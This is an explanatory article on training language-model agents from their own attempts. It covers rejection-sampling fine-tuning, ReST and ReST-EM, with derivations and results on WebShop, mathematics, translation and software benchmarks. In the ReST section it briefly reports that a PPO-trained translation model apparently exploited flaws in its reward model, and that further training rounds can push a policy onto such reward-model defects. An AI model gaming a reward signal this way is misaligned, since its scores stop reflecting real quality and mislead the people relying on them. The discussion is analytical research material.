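# Training language-model agents on their own successes and failures: rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ReST-style self-training and direct preference optimisation compared

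## Agents, trajectories and learning from demonstrations

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking through a website or running commands on a computer, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers usually start with a general-purpose model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Traditionally, an expert, which may be a person, a scripted solver or a stronger model, performs the task, and the agent learns to copy the record. But an agent can also supply its own examples. It attempts each task many times, a check sorts the attempts into successes and failures, and the developers train the model on some or all of these attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model to imitate the successes and discards the failures. ReST-style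 self-training, named after a 2023 method called reinforced self-training, repeats the cycle of attempts, sorting and training over several rounds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the failures, by pairing them with successes. Such training sometimes takes an agent well past the demonstrations it began with, but sometimes adds almost nothing. Explaining why requires a fairly exact account of what an attempt is and how a model learns from one.

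### A shopping task

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described a pattern that many agents follow. The model writes a thought in plain language, issues an action, receives an observation from the environment, and repeats the cycle. The thought affects only the text that the model reads when it picks later actions, not the environment.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions, each describing an item for the agent to find and buy. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) prints the record of one purchase, in which the agent was told to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars. The agent searched for those words and opened one of the results, a three-piece cream set at $15.99. It reasoned that the set already had three pieces, so it did not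 need to look at the options, and bought it. The store's scoring program gave the purchase 0.5 out of 1 because the agent never selected the "3pc" option. A second agent, trained further on failures, opened the same page, selected the option, bought the set and scored 1.

### Policies and trajectories

Write $x$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the agent's action at turn $t$ (with its thought included) and $o_t$ for the observation that follows. Before turn $t$ the agent has in front of it the state $s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. A policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The full record of an attempt, $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T)$, is a trajectory, and the policy gives it the probability

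$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The probability of the failed purchase has three factors, one each for searching, opening the page and buying. Each action is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so each factor is a product of token probabilities. Strictly speaking, the chance of seeing a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds, but those terms do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out when we work out how a change in the model would alter the probability. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) states that observation tokens "enter the context but receive no probability".

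### Imitating the expert

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, also known as behavioural cloning, raises the probability of what the expert did. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be all the tokens of a demonstration in order, and let $m_k$ equal 1 if the expert wrote token $y_k$ and 0 if it belongs to the instruction or to an observation. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations, training minimises

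$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_k m_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}) \Big].$$

The factors $m_k$ are the mask. The model still conditions its next action on the search results and the product page, but it is not trained to predict them. The usual reason is that a deployed agent never has to produce observations. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, adds that without the mask a model would learn to reproduce the rows that a query happened to return. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore states as a flat rule that both SFT and reinforcement learning should train only on tokens that the policy produced.

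The rule that observations should be masked is probably too absolute. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned models with and without the mask on 50,000 command-line trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the two versions of a model with 4 billion parameters solved 4.5% and 4.4% of tasks per attempt. After identical reinforcement learning, the masked version reached 5.6% and the unmasked one 7.2%. With 8 billion parameters, the unmasked version stayed slightly behind on single attempts. Masking therefore seems to do little harm in imitation alone, and its later effect seems to depend on the training that follows. The comparison did not cover RFT or DPO. Training on observations also calls for caution, because they contain a good deal of noise. *Policy and World Modeling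 Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) argues that the ordinary loss directs training effort towards this noise, and replaces that loss with one that puts less pressure on improbable tokens.

### Where imitation falls short

Collecting demonstrations from people costs money. For WebShop, Yao and colleagues recruited and trained 13 workers and collected about 1,600 human trajectories, although the dataset has more than 12,000 instructions. Even the best of these workers completed only 59.6% of their tasks. Many later demonstrations therefore come from language models. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt WebShop tasks and kept the trajectories that scored above 0.7, so some of their expert data fell short of full success.

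A deeper problem is that small errors can compound. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Over a task of $T$ steps, its chance of slipping is roughly $T\epsilon$, and one slip may bring it to a state that no demonstration contains, where it may go on erring for the rest of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that the number of extra mistakes can therefore reach $T^2\epsilon$, and that it does grow this way in some problems. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the bound allows one extra mistake in a task of 10 steps and 25 in a task of 50. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner attempts the task, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training set. If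 the expert can recover quickly from a slip, the number of extra mistakes then grows only in proportion to $T$. DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth in this bound is not inevitable. The number of demonstrations needed for a given quality need not grow with the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss, the total reward has a fixed ceiling, and the class of models is rich enough to contain the expert's policy. Language-agent training meets the first two conditions, because the SFT loss is logarithmic and a single reward for success caps the total at 1. It may not meet the third, because a model with a few billion parameters may be unable to represent the policy of the much larger model it copies. For that case, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025)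 proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that any next-token-style objective can amplify error at least in proportion to sequence length.

Theory does not settle the question, so it has to be measured. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on a larger teacher's successful repairs of software bugs. They then let the student work by itself and, in the states it reached, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then gradually rose to about 0.126. Under DAgger-style training it stayed near 0.10, and the finished agent solved 27.3% of a standard set of bugs, against 22.9% for SFT. The rise is modest, and overfitting to a fixed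 set of demonstrations might account for part of it, but it is in the direction the compounding argument predicts.

Finally, an agent trained only by imitation never learns what its own actions lead to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of SFT for agents in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, since the training data contain the expert's choices and their results but nothing about the alternatives. For example, if every demonstration for the shopping agent clicks the right option before buying, no training example contains the score of 0.5 that results from skipping it.

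### Verifiers and the agent's own attempts

An agent needs a verifier to learn from its own attempts, meaning a program, environment or model that scores them. In the simplest case, the score is a reward $r(\tau) \in \{0, 1\}$, for failure or success, given once at the end. Such a verifier typically checks only the final state, such as whether the tests pass or the right item is in the basket, and not the steps taken to reach it. WebShop gives partial credit based on the fraction of requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, scaled down if the item is of the wrong type. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success. Many real websites offer no verifier, and a form may appear to go through while half its fields are wrong.

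Attempts sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data. Expert demonstrations are off-policy, and so, strictly, are attempts saved from an earlier version of the same model. On-policy attempts pass through the states that the agent will meet, including those it reaches by mistake. But they don't show what an expert would do in those states, because the verifier supplies only a score.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method and a common point of comparison, turns those scores into training weights. For each task it samples a group of attempts from the current policy and gives attempt $i$ the normalised score

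$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it in the others, within a limit on how far one update may move the policy. With one success in a group of four, the success gets about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards such groups and samples further tasks until the batch is full; on competition mathematics this last addition to its recipe raised accuracy from 42% to 50%. A related approach keeps sampling the same task until both outcomes have occurred, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates to take $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average when the policy succeeds with probability $p$: three attempts at even odds, about a hundred when one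 in a hundred succeeds. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect too, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, in that it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts end the same way.

### Measuring an agent

Greedy accuracy is the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt when it always takes the most probable next token. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds, which for a single task with success probability $p$ is $1-(1-p)^k$; a benchmark reports the average over tasks. Agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does one that solves every task half the time. With four attempts, the first agent still scores 50%, while the second scores about 94%. Training can raise pass@1 without a similar gain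 in pass@k. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, GRPO took the masked 8-billion-parameter model from 9.2% to 12.3% at pass@1, while its pass@16 went from 24.7% to 23.6%. That fall is within the margin of error, but there was clearly no comparable gain at 16 attempts.

Much of this research uses three other environments alongside WebShop. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores, such as finding an object and cleaning or heating it, and is scored only on whether it completes the task. ScienceWorld is a text world of elementary science experiments that gives partial credit for subgoals. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by running the project's tests on the result. The version most often reported, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks.

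Scores need to be read carefully, because papers may report either average reward or success rate. On WebShop, the SFT agent of Song and colleagues has an average reward of 63.1 out of 100 but a success rate of 33%. The choice of reward threshold matters just as much for the training methods, because it determines which attempts count as successes and therefore what data each method can use.

| Method | Keeps | Discards | Optimises |
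|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Successful attempts, often alongside expert demonstrations | Failed attempts | The SFT loss, usually in one round |
| ReST-style self-training | Successful attempts from the newest policy in each round | Failed attempts in each round | The SFT loss, over repeated rounds |
| DPO | Pairs of a better and a worse attempt at the same task | Pairs with equal scores | The preferred attempt's gain in probability over the rejected one, relative to a fixed reference model |

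## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: training on successes only

In RFT, developers run SFT on the agent's own successes, so they need no new loss function and no expert on hand during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as one of the most widely used but least documented methods of its kind, with no canonical implementation. Much therefore depends on implementation choices that a short description leaves out.

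### The procedure

A typical run goes as follows.

1. Sample $N$ attempts at each training task from the current policy. The temperature, which sets how far sampling strays from the most probable token, has to be above zero, or the attempts will hardly differ.
2. Run the verifier and delete the failures. If the verifier gives graded scores, choose a threshold.
3. Delete near-duplicates among the successes.
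4. Cap the number of successes kept for any one task.
5. Add the expert demonstrations, or leave them out.
6. Fine-tune on the result with the masked SFT loss.

A threshold of 1 in step 2 removes the hair-treatment purchase that scored 0.5 on WebShop from the training data, whereas a threshold of 0.5 keeps it, so the agent learns to skip the product options.

Duplicates are easy to define in arithmetic, where two solutions with the same equations count as one, but harder to define for agents. *EvolveSearch* (2025), a paper on web-search agents, keeps only the successful attempt with the most tool calls for each query, then selects the attempts with the most calls from the current and previous rounds. This simple rule favours thorough searches, but presumably also favours searches that are longer than necessary.

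Step 6 leaves open whether to fine-tune the policy that produced the samples or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses an earlier checkpoint between two stages of reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes a clean pre-trained model on a large set of verified solutions generated by the first-stage policy, then starts the second stage from the fine-tuned model. The order of the training data can also matter. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), which worked on mathematics, obtained only marginal gains when it trained on filtered samples after its other data, and better results when it merged the two sets.

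The successes a model learns from may also come from another model. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta drew samples only from its largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on them. The recipe was the same, but the smaller models were imitating a stronger expert.

### Origins in question answering and arithmetic

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential early version in *STaR*. They gave a few worked examples to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and had it write a rationale (a short chain of reasoning) and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on them, and repeated the cycle until accuracy levelled off. They used greedy decoding, so the model made one attempt at each question per round, and questions it got wrong added nothing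 to that round's training data.

For those questions, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, asked the model to write a rationale leading to it, and then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, and the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%. GPT-J trained to give the answer directly, with no reasoning, reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions. Arguing for a given multiple-choice option seems much easier than working backwards from a number to a valid calculation.

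Zelikman and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of sampling more attempts at a higher temperature. The resulting models were worse, because more of the correct answers now came from faulty reasoning. A year later, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) succeeded with much the same method on GSM8K in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. This may be because they first fine-tuned their models on the human-written solutions and checked the arithmetic in each sampled solution as well as its final answer.

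This paper gave RFT its name. The team sampled 100 solutions per training question at a temperature of 0.7, deleted those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human solutions and fine-tuned on the combined set, starting again from the pre-trained model.

| Model | SFT accuracy | RFT accuracy | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
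|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model, with 33 billion parameters, produced the most correct solutions but gained nothing from training on them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the model had largely memorised the training questions and kept solving them in the same way. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they skipped the deduplication and trained on every correct solution, accuracy stayed about the same, so the dozens of repeats per question were adding little. When they pooled the solutions of all five models, the largest model's accuracy rose to 57.9%, so it could still learn from other models' correct solutions.

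Getting varied solutions by sampling alone takes many samples. For the smallest LLaMA model, going from 1 sample per question to 25 raised the number of distinct solutions from 1.17 to 2.93, and 100 samples raised it to 5.25. Pooling solutions from the four smaller models gave 12.84 and raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3%, though it was then learning partly from larger models. The effect of model size may also be partly due to the sampling settings. At a temperature of 1.0 the largest model found 4.77 distinct solutions per question, nearly as many as the others, but Yuan and colleagues did not pursue this setting because of the cost.

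### Why the first update is a policy gradient

RFT looks like imitation, but its first step is also a step of reinforcement learning. For a single task, let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward, which with a 0/1 reward is the probability of success. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \,\big].$$

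This is the ordinary policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows it is called REINFORCE. Suppose that $K$ of $N$ sampled attempts succeed. As Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the estimate from this batch can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) \;=\; \frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,r_i=1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

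Failures have zero reward, so they contribute nothing to the left-hand side, which equals the SFT gradient on the successes multiplied by the success rate. The two updates therefore have the same direction and differ only in length.

The equivalence holds for the policy gradient without a baseline. A baseline is a number subtracted from every reward, such as the group average in GRPO, and it gives failures a negative weight, whereas RFT gives them zero weight. Failures as a whole still become less likely under RFT, because probabilities sum to one, but the training data contain nothing about which failures to avoid.

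There are other conditions, which real pipelines often break. The model being trained has to be the one that produced the samples, but Zelikman and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both restarted from the pre-trained model. The loss also has to sum the token losses in each attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) averages them in its SFT objective, so each token in a long attempt counts for less.

With several tasks, the weighting between them matters too. If all successes go into one pool with equal weight, the first update still follows the gradient of the average success rate. If developers first average the successes within each task, so that every task counts equally, training instead raises roughly the average of $\log p$, where $p$ is a task's success rate, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so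 compared with the pooled rule, a task with a success rate of 0.02 gains 45 times as much weight as one with a rate of 0.9. A cap on successes per task falls between the two. Davis and Recht see no theoretical reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain average, since a sufficiently flexible model would solve every task under either. The choice can still matter for a model that has limited capacity or trains only briefly.

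### What changes on fixed samples

RFT and REINFORCE begin to differ after the first update, when the samples no longer come from the current model. REINFORCE would then draw new samples, whereas RFT keeps training on the old ones, often for several passes.

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the samples and $p_0$ its success rate on a task. On fixed samples, RFT pulls the model towards the distribution

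$$\pi_0^{+}(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{p_0},$$

which is the sampling policy with its failures removed and the rest scaled up. In the terms of *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), it minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target to the model. Suppose the policy solves a task in one way 1% of the time, in another way 4% of the time, and otherwise fails. The target then uses the first solution 20% of the time and the second 80%, and never fails. So even a single round has an ambitious goal, but the target contains no solution that $\pi_0$ could not already produce. In practice it contains fewer still, because the developers only have a finite sample. In 32 attempts, the 1% solution fails to appear about 72% of the time, and the model then trains towards the other one alone.

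Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same objective as a lower bound on the expected reward. The argument is short. The expected reward of the new policy can be computed from the old policy's samples by weighting each with the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$. For any positive $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$, and therefore

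$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\, r(\tau)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\!\left[ r(\tau)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\Big)\right].$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ on the right depends on $\theta$, so maximising the right-hand side is exactly RFT. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a more general version of this derivation. The two sides have the same value and slope when $\pi_\theta = \pi_0$, which is the case at the first update. The bound gets looser as the model moves away from $\pi_0$, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes. A success that has become twice as likely counts as 2 in the true objective and 1.69 in the bound; one that has become ten times as likely counts as 10 and 3.3.

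Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by putting a version of the ratio back into the loss, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The ratio is awkward to use for agents because it is a product over every token the agent wrote. Small differences multiply over a long trajectory, so a few attempts can dominate the update. Kim and Barke cite this variance as one reason related methods usually clip or omit the ratio.

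Leaving out the failures does make training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that an objective made only of successes has an upper bound, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. Giving failures a negative weight removes that bound, so the objective keeps improving as their probability falls towards zero, however much this damages the model.

### Easy tasks fill the training set

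RFT collects more examples of tasks the agent already solves often. With 32 attempts per task, three tasks with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 would yield on average about 29, 10 and 0.6 successful examples, respectively.

| Success rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success | Expected number kept with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28.8 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | over 99.9% | 8.8 |
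| 0.02 | 0.64 | 48% | 0.64 |

Without a cap, the easy task supplies 74% of the expected training set, while the hardest task supplies 1.6%. The hardest task has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%, of producing at least one success, so about 52 out of a hundred such tasks would be missing from the training set.

A cap of 10 successes per task lowers the easy task's share of the training set to 52% and raises the hardest task's share to 3.3%. The middle task averages 8.8 successes rather than 9.6 because the cap trims batches that have more than 10. The set still leans towards easy tasks because a cap removes surplus successes but doesn't add any where they are scarce. Even with a cap of one, the hardest task would contribute 0.48 examples on average and each of the others almost exactly 1.

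The counts overstate how much this matters for the first update. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single adjustable number (a logit) sets the agent's success rate $p$ on each task. Each success pushes that number up by $1 - p$, which is small when the agent nearly always succeeds. The total push is about 2.9 for the easy task, 6.7 for the middle one and 0.6 for the hardest. At a success rate of 1, the expected push would be zero because the pushes from different trajectories would cancel out on average. In a real model, the sampled trajectories still gain probability, and they gain more with every further pass over the data. The agent then uses a narrower range of solutions on a task it could already do. This fits the trouble Yuan and colleagues had with their 33-billion-parameter model, which solved its training questions 89% of the time.

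*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular training set whose solutions come from GPT-3.5. The set had no correct solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source, the MATH collection of competition problems. The hardest level was the largest in MATH but accounted for only 10.5% of the sampled solutions. *DART-Math* instead keeps sampling until each problem has a set number of correct solutions, which is either the same for all problems or increases with the share of failed attempts. Models trained on these sets did better across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on an ordinary filtered set of the same size, about 590,000 examples. This suggests that the weighting between tasks matters, although a separate model generated all the solutions, so this was not self-training.

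The remedy requires many more attempts. Ten successes take about 11 attempts on the easy task above and 500 on the hardest. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* reduces the number by working in stages, for instance making 2 attempts at each problem, then 10 at the harder ones and 100 at the hardest. At a success rate of 0.02, a hundred attempts produce at least one success 87% of the time. This is feasible when an attempt is a page of algebra, but an agent's attempt may involve a hundred tool calls, and neither paper tested its scheme on agents.

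Hints like those in STaR produce successes on hard tasks with less sampling, but they also change which successes the model learns from. Kim and Barke give an example in which a model finds correct solution A 1% of the time and correct solution B 4% of the time. With a hint, it finds A 10% of the time and B 2%, so its overall success rate rises from 5% to 12%. Training on the hinted samples has the same expected effect as training without the hint but with rewards of 10 for A and 0.5 for B. This helps if A is a good method that the model rarely finds. But in a small simulation where the guidance favoured solutions worth half the full reward, the policy settled on those and never reached the better ones.

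### Filtering an agent's own trajectories

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, but *daVinci-Agency* (2026) tests the filter directly on software agents. Its tasks come from chains of related code changes in nine open-source projects, and its full trajectories average 116 tool calls. GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, generated the trajectories and was then fine-tuned on them, so the training data was self-generated.

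GLM-4.6 was also the verifier. It compared each attempt with the change the projects' developers had made and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.8 as the threshold for acceptance. It could also send comments back to the agent for up to three rounds of revision. Because it had access to the correct solution, its comments may have worked somewhat like the hints in STaR, and some of the accepted trajectories are probably better than GLM-4.6 would have managed alone.

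The ablation tested what the filter contributes by comparing training with and without it, on 1,181 queries each. The benchmarks cover software repair (SWE-bench), general tool use (Toolathlon), data-science code (DS-1000), customer service (τ²-bench retail) and scientific programming (SciCode).

| Model | SWE-bench | Toolathlon | DS-1000 | τ²-bench retail | SciCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
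| GLM-4.6 | 0.608 | 0.157 | 0.522 | 0.675 | 0.062 | 0.405 |
| Trained on unfiltered trajectories | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.322 | 0.568 | 0.046 | 0.205 |
| Trained on filtered trajectories | 0.618 | 0.144 | 0.544 | 0.632 | 0.169 | 0.421 |

Without the filter, the SWE-bench score fell from 0.608 to 0.090, a larger drop than theory would suggest. If a model trains on all of its own attempts, good and bad, the expected first update is zero because the data reflect what it already does. Some drift over repeated passes would be unsurprising, but not a fall this large. *daVinci-Agency* attributes it to noise in the unfiltered data. Part of the cause could be that GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories in different agent software from that used for the SWE-bench test. But the filtered trajectories came from the same software as the unfiltered ones and did no such harm, so something in the rejected attempts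 must have been especially damaging. Endless loops and abandoned work are possible causes, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

The evidence that training with the filter helps is much weaker than the evidence that training without it hurts. With the filter, the average score across the five benchmarks rose by 0.016, but only because of SciCode. The average over the other four fell by 0.006, with lower scores on Toolathlon and τ²-bench retail.

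## ReST and ReST-EM: repeating the sampling and the training

A single round of RFT trains on the starting policy's successful attempts. The trained policy usually succeeds more often, including on some tasks that produced no success the first time, so an obvious next step is to sample from the new policy and train again. ReST and ReST-EM both repeat this loop, but they differ in how they handle graded rewards and in which model they fine-tune each round. Most of the careful experiments on them concern translation, mathematics and short programs, and there is less evidence on agents.

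### Grow and Improve

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues developed the method for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). They started from a model trained by SFT on human translations. Their verifier was a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements to score a proposed translation against its source sentence.

ReST has an outer loop and an inner loop. In the outer loop, a Grow step samples many translations of every training sentence from the current policy (100 each on IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset), scores them, and adds them to the human translations. In the inner loop, an Improve step drops every translation that scores below a threshold and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Each later Improve step raises the threshold and continues training the model from the previous step, at a lower learning rate because the remaining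 dataset is smaller and easier to overfit. The thresholds came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy from the last Improve step then generates the next Grow dataset.

Each Grow step is followed by several Improve steps because sampling takes the most compute, and one batch of samples can be used for several rounds of training. A threshold at or above the policy's average reward keeps only samples that score above that average, so a model that reproduced them faithfully would be better than the policy that generated them. A single threshold for all sentences can leave the hardest ones with no examples, an imbalance that also affects RFT. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the top few per cent of translations for each sentence, and got generally similar results.

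On IWSLT 2014 the average rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Adding the model's own samples without a filter raised the reward by only 1 point, so nearly all of the first round's gain came from filtering. The second Grow step added another 5.3 points on this dataset, but 0.8 on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset.

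The comparison with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm) is less informative than it looks. PPO gained 0.7 points of reward, while its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that PPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model, but with so small a gain and so large a drop, the run may simply have been a poor one.

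ReST had trouble with the reward model too. When human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, every version of ReST beat the SFT model, but the raters' ranking of the versions did not match the reward model's. The raters scored the version with one Grow step highest, although the learned reward kept rising with more Grow steps. This is probably because the reward model had learned mostly from good translations and became less reliable as the policy's output moved away from the reward model's training data. The reward model had visible defects from the start, such as sometimes giving a translation a higher score when a sentence in it was repeated. Each extra round can train the policy further on such defects. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting fresh human ratings between Grow steps and retraining the reward model on them, but did not try it.

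### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted the loop to problems where a program can check the answer. They named their version, ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the relevant data is unobserved, in this case what a successful attempt looks like.

Take one task, and let $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)$ be the policy's probability of success. Let $q$ be any distribution over successful attempts. Multiplying and dividing by $q$, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), gives

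$$\log J(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] =: L(q,\theta).$$

The algorithm raises the lower bound $L$ in two alternating steps. The E-step holds the current policy $\theta_t$ fixed and chooses the best $q$. The two sides are equal when the ratio inside the brackets is the same for every attempt, which requires

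$$q_{t+1}(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\theta_t}(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{J(\theta_t)}.$$

In practice this means sampling from the current policy and weighting each sample by its reward. The M-step holds $q_{t+1}$ fixed and chooses the best $\theta$. Only $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ depends on $\theta$, so the M-step maximises the reward-weighted log-likelihood:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\big[\, r(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

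With rewards of 0 and 1, the E-step deletes the failures and the M-step is SFT on the successes, so one round of ReST-EM is one round of RFT. The derivation adds a guarantee about repeating it:

$$\log J(\theta_{t+1}) \;\ge\; L(q_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \;\ge\; L(q_{t+1},\theta_t) \;=\; \log J(\theta_t).$$

The success rate therefore cannot fall from one round to the next, provided that the samples represent $q$ well and fine-tuning improves the bound. This guarantee covers only the tasks in the training set. The divisor $J(\theta_t)$ differs between tasks, and Singh and colleagues leave it out of their objective, so easy tasks get more weight, as they do when RFT pools all its successes.

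The argument also holds when an attempt is more than a single piece of text. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, gave essentially the same derivation for agents, with $\tau$ a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, and applied it across web, household, game and tool-use environments. They also mixed the expert demonstrations back into the training data in every round. The derivation does not require this, but it helps keep the agent near behaviour known to work. Part of the method's appeal is that the M-step is simple. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which a model learns to write its own training data, adopted ReST-EM after GRPO and PPO proved unstable on that problem.

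Repeating the two steps helps because they are not exact. The developers draw a limited number of samples and stop training early, and what the model learns on one task carries over to others. If both steps were exact, a second round would change nothing, because the filtered distribution contains no failures and a model that matched it perfectly would succeed every time.

The carry-over is probably the most important of these. The earlier task with a 2% success rate has a 48% chance of producing at least one success in 32 attempts. If training on related tasks raises the rate to 10%, another 32 attempts will produce a success 97% of the time. Making all 64 attempts in the first round, at the old rate, gives a 73% chance.

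### No thresholds, and a fresh start each round

ReST's rising thresholds are useful only when rewards can take more than two values. If every attempt scores 0 or 1, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 keep the same attempts, so a second Improve step would only train the model further on the same data. ReST-EM therefore has one Improve step for each round of sampling.

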